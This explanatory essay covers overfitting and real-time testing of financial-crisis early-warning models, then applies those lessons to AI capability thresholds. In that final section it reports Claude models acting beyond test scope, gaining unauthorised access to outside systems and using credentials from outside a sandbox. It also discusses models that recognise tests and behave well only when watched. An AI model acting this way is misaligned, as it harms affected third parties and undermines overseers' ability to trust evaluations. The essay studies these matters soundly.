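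The data are monthly and cover only the United States, and the "crises" are the starts of recessions, many of which involve no financial crisis. Bei and Zhu do not state which years the holdout covers or how many recessions begin in it, but their results allow an estimate of its length. One of their models, which combined the others, had an accuracy of 24 per cent at the 18-month horizon and did no better than chance. Its scores match those of a model that gives a warning every month, so about 24 per cent of the holdout months must have fallen in the 18 months before a recession. One recession would account for 18 such months, which implies a holdout of about 75 months, and two would imply about 150.

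The United States entered only two recessions between 2002 and 2025, in the winter of 2007–08 and in early 2020, so the holdout probably contains one, or two at most. If the holdout is the last 75 or so usable months, its only recession is the one the pandemic caused. No economic indicator from 2018 or 2019 could have predicted a pandemic, so a nearly perfect score would be a coincidence.

With only one recession in the holdout, an AUC of 0.99 shows little more than that estimated risk was higher during one 18-month stretch than in the rest of the period. A slow-moving indicator that happened to peak at the right time would produce the same result. Bei and Zhu also had many chances to find such a result, because they tested seven models at three horizons. The 21 holdout AUCs range from 0.32 to 0.99.

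A forecaster would have had to choose a model before seeing the holdout. On the validation data, which Bei and Zhu used for tuning, the logit that later reached an AUC of 0.99 had only 0.68 at the same horizon. The neural network had the best validation AUC, 0.87, but a forecaster who chose it for that reason would have got 0.66 on the holdout. The combined model ranked the holdout months almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but at its threshold it gave a warning every month, so the warnings would have been useless.

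## Real-time data and warnings issued before the event

A recursive test keeps later crises out of a model, but researchers usually run it on today's version of the data. A forecaster in 2006 did not yet have some of these figures, and statistical agencies have since revised others. The forecaster also had to estimate every trend without knowing what credit or house prices would do next.

A data vintage is the set of figures as they stood on a given date. American statisticians publish three estimates of a quarter's GDP, one, two and three months after the quarter ends, and revise them again in later years. Credit figures come out about two and a half months after the quarter ends. Agencies sometimes change a definition and revise the whole history of a series to match.

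### The last point of a trend

Trends cause trouble even if nobody revises a single figure. Suppose a country's ratio of credit to GDP is 100 per cent for four years and 110 per cent in the fifth. A straight line fitted to the five years by least squares reaches 106 in year 5, so the gap is 4 percentage points. Three years later, an analyst fits the line again to all eight years:

| Ratio in years 6 to 8 | Trend in year 5 | Gap in year 5 |
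|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 106.0 | +4.0 |
| 120, 130, 140 | 115.5 | −5.5 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 101.3 | +8.7 |

The ratio in year 5, the first year of the boom, is 110 in every row. If credit keeps booming, the later data raise the trend line and year 5 ends up below it. If credit falls back, year 5 ends up twice as far above trend as it appeared at the time.

The Basel rules use a more flexible trend, the Hodrick–Prescott filter. For a ratio c, it finds the trend g that minimises

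Σ(cₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) − (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ gives a smoother trend, and the Basel gap uses a very large λ of 400,000. The filter uses data from both sides in the middle of a series, but only earlier data at the end.

### Sixty-three vintages of the American credit gap

*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) measures how much real-time estimates of the US credit-to-GDP gap differ from later ones. It uses 63 vintages of the ratio, one for each quarter from 1995 to 2010, to calculate the gap in three ways. The true real-time gap for a quarter uses the data available at the time. The quasi real-time gap uses the latest vintage, but only up to that quarter. The final gap uses all the data available at the end of 2010.

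The first two were much alike, so revised figures were a minor problem. Both differed from the final gap by about as much as the gap itself, because the trend at the end of the series was so unreliable. Edge and Meisenzahl therefore used the quasi real-time gap to study a longer period, 1980 to 2010. They assumed that supervisors would act when the gap was in the top tenth of its past values:

| Trend | Correlation with final gap | Opposite sign | Signals the final gap confirmed | Final signals also seen at the time |
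|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.97 | 11% | 39% | 100% |
| Hodrick–Prescott, λ = 400,000 | 0.73 | 27% | 40% | 91% |
| Hodrick–Prescott, λ = 1,600 | 0.41 | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| Cubic curve | 0.37 | 39% | 21% | 30% |
| Three joined cubic curves | −0.11 | 66% | 3% | 4% |

Supervisors using the Basel trend would have detected nearly all the episodes that still look excessive in hindsight, but they would have acted in more than twice as many quarters as the final gap justified. The draft Basel rules gave banks a year to raise the extra capital, but 38 per cent of the signals had disappeared after one more year of data.

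The bottom rows show overfitting. American credit rose steeply relative to GDP in the 1980s and then fell back. A flexible curve at first included the rise in the trend, then was revised down when the rise reversed. The straight line never followed the rise, so later data hardly changed it. But Edge and Meisenzahl do not recommend a straight line, because the credit-to-GDP ratio has no fixed trend to return to and the line would create cycles that are not there.

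They also estimated the effect on lending of acting on two signals, in late 2001 and mid-2003, that the final gap did not confirm. Raising required capital by two percentage points would have cut lending by $45 billion to $141 billion after the first signal and by $53 billion to $162 billion after the second. The higher figures assume that banks would also have added another percentage point of capital as a precaution. In that case, inflation-adjusted bank lending would have shrunk in 2002, just after a recession, instead of staying flat.

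Edge and Meisenzahl, however, called a signal false if the final gap did not confirm it, whether or not a banking crisis followed. The United States did have a banking crisis, starting in 2007, and the boom before it raised the final trend for 2003, just as the boom in the example raised the trend for year 5. A signal in mid-2003 was too early for the usual three-year window, but it is hard to call it a mistake merely because credit then grew even faster. For an early warning system, the gap as calculated at the time only has to be higher before crises than in calm periods.

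Warning of a crisis before it happens requires a threshold fitted to credit-to-GDP gaps as estimated at the time. With the Basel trend, the quasi real-time gap averaged 2.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2010, while the final gap averaged about zero. A threshold based on final gaps would therefore have been crossed too often in real time.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The Credit-to-GDP gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, accept that many criticisms of the gap are factually accurate, but argue that the critics misread its role, which is to give supervisors a common starting point. The Basel proposal left room for judgement, but Edge and Meisenzahl doubt that judgement would always have helped, since officials who believed in late 2001 that risks were building might have raised capital requirements despite the recession.

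### Past data, but a threshold from the whole sample

Many studies described as "real time" are quasi real-time tests. Alessi and Detken computed their signals from past data but chose the percentiles using all the booms. They allowed for publication delays, which matter particularly for house prices, but used the latest data vintage.

If the American results hold elsewhere, using the latest revised data did little to distort the results for the researchers' credit indicators. They warn that it may have made variables such as GDP, which agencies revise heavily, look like better predictors than they were. The choice of percentile is the more serious problem.

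One wave of booms, from 2005 to 2007, had played no part in choosing the percentiles. The two indicators that had performed best on the earlier booms were the gaps from trend in global private credit and in global M1, a narrow measure of money. During the new wave, the credit gap gave persistent warnings but the money gap gave none. A central banker using both in 2006 would have received conflicting signals from indicators with good track records.

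### Currency crises with the forecasts of the day

Past versions of economic data are scarce outside the richest countries, so few studies of crises in emerging economies use them. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier studies that used them. Gunther and Moore found that a warning system for banks did better with revised figures than with first releases. Reagle and Salvatore estimated a model of the 1997–98 Asian crisis with the World Bank's original 1996 data and again with two later updates, and the estimates changed significantly.

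Boonman and colleagues fitted a logit to 15 emerging economies from 1991 to 2010, a period with 33 currency crises. Then they used it to predict the nine crises from 2011 to 2017, counting a warning as correct in the four quarters before a crisis. They did this once with the data available in October 2018 and once with economists' consensus forecasts of the indicators, made a year ahead. They report the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives relative usefulness at equal weights:

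| Probability threshold | 1991–2010, in-sample | 2011–2017, revised data | 2011–2017, forecasts of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

In every row, the larger loss comes between the first two columns, when the model is applied to new crises but still has good data. At the 25 per cent threshold, the new crises account for a loss of 0.19 and the poorer data for another 0.11. Boonman and colleagues emphasise the smaller loss, between the last two columns, and conclude that models do worse with the data available at the time.

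The second loss also rests on few observations. At 25 per cent, the model caught 27 of the 35 pre-crisis quarters with revised data and 23 with forecasts, a difference of four quarters, which is the length of the run-up to a single crisis. False alarms fell slightly, from 35 to 32. Venezuela's 2013 crisis was the only one that the model caught at all four thresholds with revised data and missed at all four with forecasts.

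The threshold with the best in-sample score was 25 per cent, but 15 per cent worked better when the inputs were forecasts. This could be luck, but consensus forecasts also average many opinions, which smooths out extremes, so a model that uses them will seldom estimate a very high risk. A threshold fitted to actual figures is then too high.

The test was harder than real forecasting in one respect, because a forecaster usually has published figures for most of the past year and does not need to rely on year-old predictions. It was easier in another, because no forecasts existed for the credit cycle or for how far the exchange rate was above its trend, so Boonman and colleagues used revised data for these in both versions. The exchange rate measure had the largest effect in the model, and the test cannot show how much worse it would have performed if its trend had been estimated without later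 data.

### Models that were in use

*Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) covers models that people were running before the crises came. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had tracked several models of currency crises since 1999. Of the two with long horizons, one did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while the results for the other were inconclusive. Two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

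One clear success among four models is modest evidence. If none of the four had any skill and their results were independent, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that at least one passed a test at the 5 per cent level. But the result is more valuable than most higher scores in this field, because nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit the outcomes.

*International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the IMF's economic forecasts and its early warning system had "not performed well in anticipating prior crises". It added that crises had been hard for all forecasters to predict.

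After 2008 the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, set up an Early Warning Exercise. According to the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), the exercise is meant to identify unlikely but damaging events, show how officials could recognise them, and set out the policy changes they would require. This may be more useful to a finance minister than a probability from a logit model, but it is harder to score. If a list names ten independent dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them happens and the list looks wrong, even though the probabilities were correct. Scoring such warnings requires a stated probability and a deadline for each.

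Live warnings can also change the outcome. Boonman and colleagues cite Bussière's "impossibility theorem," which holds that if a government acts on a warning and prevents the crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm. A warning can instead frighten investors and set off the crisis. A test on old data has neither problem, since nobody could have reacted to a model that did not yet exist.

### Freezing a model

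Even a perfect archive of vintages leaves hindsight in the test. A researcher who runs a model on the figures of 2006 already knows that house prices and credit are worth including, and which countries got into trouble. Only a rule fixed before the event is free of this knowledge. To freeze one, the researcher would deposit a dated public record of:

- the countries and indicators, with the source of each series, the release to use, the method for calculating any trend, and a substitute in case an agency discontinues the series;
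- the model's coefficients, or the code that will re-estimate them on set dates;
- the threshold, or the preference parameter that determines it;
- the pre-crisis window;
- the definition of a crisis, or the name of the database that will decide;
- the scoring rule, the benchmark to beat and the date of scoring.

If any item is left out, the researcher can choose it after the crisis. The window is easy to forget. Without a stated window, the designer of a model that warned 14 quarters before a crisis will be tempted to count that as a success, and a critic will point to the 12-quarter limit in earlier papers.

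A threshold derived from preferences is the easiest part to freeze, because it needs no data. Freezing the re-estimation procedure is harder, because the code has to run unchanged for years. The record also has to include every frozen model. If 20 teams each deposit a model and only the most successful team publicises its result, readers again see only the best of 20 attempts.

### The wait for the next wave

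The main drawback of testing warnings issued before the event is the long wait for new crises. In the 15 countries that Boonman and colleagues studied, no new currency crisis began between the start of 2003 and the middle of 2008. *Anticipating the Next Crisis* (Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa, 2009) describes nearly a decade of calm after the emerging market crises of the 1990s. In rich countries, the two big waves of banking crises were about 16 years apart.

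The next wave of crises may provide little evidence of whether an indicator works. Suppose a worldwide indicator is unrelated to crises and is on a quarter of the time. It has a 25 per cent chance of being on before the next wave, a 6 per cent chance of being on before both of the next two, and a 1.6 per cent chance of being on before all of the next three. Ruling out luck at the usual 5 per cent level would therefore take three correctly predicted waves, or about 30 years if waves come once a decade.

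A single wave of crises provides more evidence about a frozen model if the model distinguishes between countries, but the crises in that wave are not independent tests. Seven of the nine later crises in the data of Boonman and colleagues began in 2014 or 2015, three of them in the same quarter.

By the time a second wave arrived, the frozen model might be 20 years old. Banks, regulations and statistics would have changed, and the model's designers would probably have replaced it with something better, though each replacement would start with no record of its own.

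## AI capability thresholds with almost no incidents

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards for a model. The abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon and doing AI research without human researchers. AI developers are setting thresholds for catastrophes that have never happened, whereas economists can learn from earlier waves of banking crises, even though they may wait more than a decade for the next one.

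### Three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework for its Claude models, includes a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic must then maintain filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. The threshold has no numerical definition and is based on threat analysis, which means reasoning about who might attempt an attack and what stops them today.

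The policy's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, so two years' progress in one would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic's plans for this level include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. It must also get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. The policy gives no data to support the factors of five and two, which look like expert judgement.

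The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses computation instead, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. When negotiators agreed on the number in December 2023, the Commission noted that it covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini, then the most advanced models.

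Training computation, like credit relative to GDP, is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. The connection also changes over time. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a developer can match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a ninth of the computation, well below the threshold.

### What there is to fit

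A researcher can calculate a miss rate from 22 banking crises, but the miss rate is undefined when there have been no catastrophes. The researcher can then count only false alarms, so the threshold that best fits the record is one that no AI model ever reaches. Logit models with ordinary country effects fail in the same way when they give a country without crises an infinite warning level.

Even with no catastrophes to learn from, developers and regulators can overfit a threshold to minor incidents, a handful of benchmarks, or the models that happen to exist, as with the EU's threshold.

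Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one source of minor incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was usual for the institute at the time, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate would probably be between 11 and 35 per cent. But the runs shared a model and a test set-up, so they resemble the eight quarters before one crisis more than 43 separate cases.

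Four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, have even more in common. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), they all happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

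A threshold fitted to these incidents would mostly reflect one faulty test set-up. Given the seven-month delay, a record of no incidents also means only that none have been found so far.

### What zero catastrophes can show

Suppose that every release of a new model carries the same independent risk p of a catastrophe. The probability of n releases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that such a record leaves open, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the p that makes this probability 0.05:

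p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is rough for small n, so the table gives exact values:

| Releases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty quiet releases are therefore compatible with a risk of 14 per cent per release, which would mean a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 20. This figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true risk could be tiny. The observed frequency is zero. The penalty that Pigini used for countries without crises would give 2.4 per cent, and Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary quiet release, gives 4.5 per cent. The record is not enough to determine which of these is closest.

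The 14 per cent bound wrongly treats the releases as independent. Successive models share training methods, data and safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the next. If the correlation between the 20 releases were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent releases under the survey formula used earlier for crisis waves, and the bound would rise to 79 per cent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one error that affected a large number of observations. The filters were off for eleven months, according to a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If none of the chats led to harm, the formula would put the risk at no more than about two in 100 million per chat. But the chats were mostly short and came from paid contractors, so they are little evidence of what an attacker could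 do without the filters. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and said that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

Releases are not comparable either, because each generation of models can do more than the one before. If the risk doubled with every release, most of the total risk would come from the last few, and 20 releases without an incident would rule out only a risk above 86 per cent for the latest. Safeguards also change between releases. If nobody has misused a model with strong filters, the reason may be the filters or the model's limited ability, and a capability threshold concerns only the ability.

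### Thresholds that changed as models improved

Anthropic has published every version of its policy since September 2023, along with its reasons for the changes. These are the ones that matter most for its thresholds:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously leads to more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | At the levels first considered, the ability did not require them |
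| October 2024 | An overall argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests specified in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear |
| May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
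| July 2026 | AI research that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not cross the threshold | The trend might then continue instead of accelerating |

Some of these changes came when models were close to a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the rewrite dropped the commitment to pause development. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

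The July change has the clearest effect on measurement. Suppose progress without AI tools had slowed from ninefold to threefold growth a year, and the tools brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, because two successive threefold increases make a ninefold increase. But total progress would only match the old trend, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to turn into a measurement.

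That reasoning is sound, but Anthropic made the change one week before the date of the models that the evaluation group METR later reviewed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A crisis researcher who redefines the warning window after seeing the signals can likewise fit the window to those signals, even if the new window is better.

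The later record does not suggest that Anthropic was simply avoiding the threshold. On 10 November it declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that that model probably did not meet it. At the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy requires delays only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, so a model crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause.

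### A measurement of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

The numbers behind that decision are very close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version METR saw. The public report put AI's speed-up of research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

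METR then estimated how fast the models themselves were improving, using an index that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about the benchmark tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An analyst could therefore use a reasonable method and put Anthropic either far below the threshold or well above it.

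The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. To guard against this, the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained past progress, over at least three generations of models. But three generations is a very short record, and a developer that has just had one exceptional period will find the threshold harder to reach.

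METR's staff did not rely on the index alone. Most of those involved thought that the rate had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if it had risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore mostly have to trust METR's judgement, whereas they can rescore the results of the decision-tree study by Davis and colleagues.

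### Trials, forecasts and tests of ability

Researchers have no catastrophes to learn from, so they measure things that should come before one. The most direct method is a controlled trial of how much a model helps novices. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI models completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

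The trial found no significant benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by nearly four-fifths, almost tripling it, or anything in between. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent with reasonable reliability would take more than 300 people in each group. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results came out in 2026.

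Expert forecasts are quicker to collect than incident data. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Rejecting the higher figure would take about 200 years without such an epidemic, too long for the check to be useful. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test in 2025 indicated that a model already had. If they were that wrong about something that can be tested, their estimates of harm also deserve less confidence.

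Tests of dangerous abilities provide far more data than incidents do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. With this many cases, the sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the improvement is real. But a developer can't tell from a precise measurement of ability which score would be dangerous. In finance, past crises provide the evidence for linking an indicator's level to danger.

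A test can also be too easy. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged from the available evidence that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks alone did not show this. If models solve nearly every task, their scores bunch near the top, and a threshold set there may reflect only the difficulty of the few remaining tasks. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also reached their ceiling by August, according to ai.rud.is.

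Staff surveys can fill some of the gap, but they have their own problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR criticised the small sample and framing of the staff survey behind the argument, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. That reason relies on an absence of reported events, and Anthropic could not have used it before releasing the model.

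### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a credit boom, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. Pogorelec reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

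Suppose a hypothetical model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaved in 3.1 per cent of all tests, it would be misbehaving in 31 per cent of the tests it believed were real. Running more of the same tests would make the 3.1 per cent figure more precise but would not reveal the 31 per cent. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and its improvement could be genuine, but the test score is consistent with both explanations.

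METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the wider case for safety. Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

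This last doubt concerns the miss rate, which is how often the report's methods would give a verdict of "low" when the risk is not low. It limits how much the report can prove. Suppose the methods would give that verdict 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it is not. Someone who began with even odds should then be only 56 per cent confident that the risk is low after reading the verdict. If the miss rate were just 10 per cent, the same verdict would justify 90 per cent confidence. Nobody knows the real figures. The review was also fairly light and was based only on the internal version of the report.

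### Thresholds that are argued for but not fitted

One defence of capability thresholds is that nobody estimated them from past catastrophes, so they cannot be overfitted to those events. The threshold for known biological weapons follows from an argument about what keeps such weapons out of most people's hands, and that argument would be just as good if the first attack happened in a way nobody expected. A regulator can also derive a cut-off by weighing the harm of each kind of error. If missing a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the 1 − μ rule requires action at a probability of 0.1 per cent, whatever happened in the past.

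But that rule needs calibrated probabilities, and the table above shows that it would take 3,000 independent quiet releases to rule out a probability above 0.1 per cent. The rule only moves the difficulty from setting the threshold to estimating the probability. A critic can add that a threshold that hasn't been fitted to data is simply untested. Economists can discard a bad crisis model when it eventually misses a crisis, as several models did in 2008, but a bad capability threshold may look adequate until the first catastrophe.

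The critics' case is strongest against thresholds that depend on measurement, such as the doubling of AI progress. Developers have revised these thresholds while looking at their own models, and the measured result can depend on which assumptions an analyst prefers. The defence is more convincing for the threshold on known weapons, because its definition names a kind of person and a kind of harm. Even there, someone has to decide which test score counts as "significantly" helping, and could fit that decision to the models at hand.

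### Which remedies from finance carry over

Several remedies don't depend on data from catastrophes. A developer can freeze a definition in advance, including the baseline period, the index and the person who decides, as a forecaster can freeze a crisis model. Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance because they went out of date, which is a reasonable objection to using old tests alone. But it could still report the result under both the old and the new definition for a year or two after each change, so that readers could see whether the revision had altered the conclusion.

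Reporting every reasonable version of an estimate is also useful for AI thresholds, as in METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9. So is treating a result near the threshold as uncertain instead of as a pass. A developer could agree beforehand to apply the stronger safeguards whenever the threshold falls inside the range. That would cause more false alarms, but it would remove the temptation to argue over a figure like 1.97.

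Developers could pool minor incidents, as economists pool data across countries, but competitors would have to share embarrassing details and agree on what to count. Researchers could also use cross-validation to check whether a benchmark predicts the results of novice trials, holding out whole families of models because related models are near-copies. This would test the link between two measures of ability, but not the link between ability and catastrophe.

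Calculating relative usefulness or the AUC, testing warnings recursively, and checking whether a stated risk of 0.1 per cent is correct all require data on real catastrophes. Randomisation tests don't help either, because reshuffling an empty list of events leaves it unchanged.

Developers can, however, create artificial events to test the systems that are supposed to catch problems. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods adversarially and to compare its own search for ways around its filters with that of outside participants. A developer could go further by secretly planting known flaws in models and counting how many the auditors find. If they found all 20 of 20 independent and comparable flaws, the miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, just as with the releases. If they found all 300 of 300, the upper bound would fall to 1 per cent, but only for flaws of the kind that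 people know how to plant.
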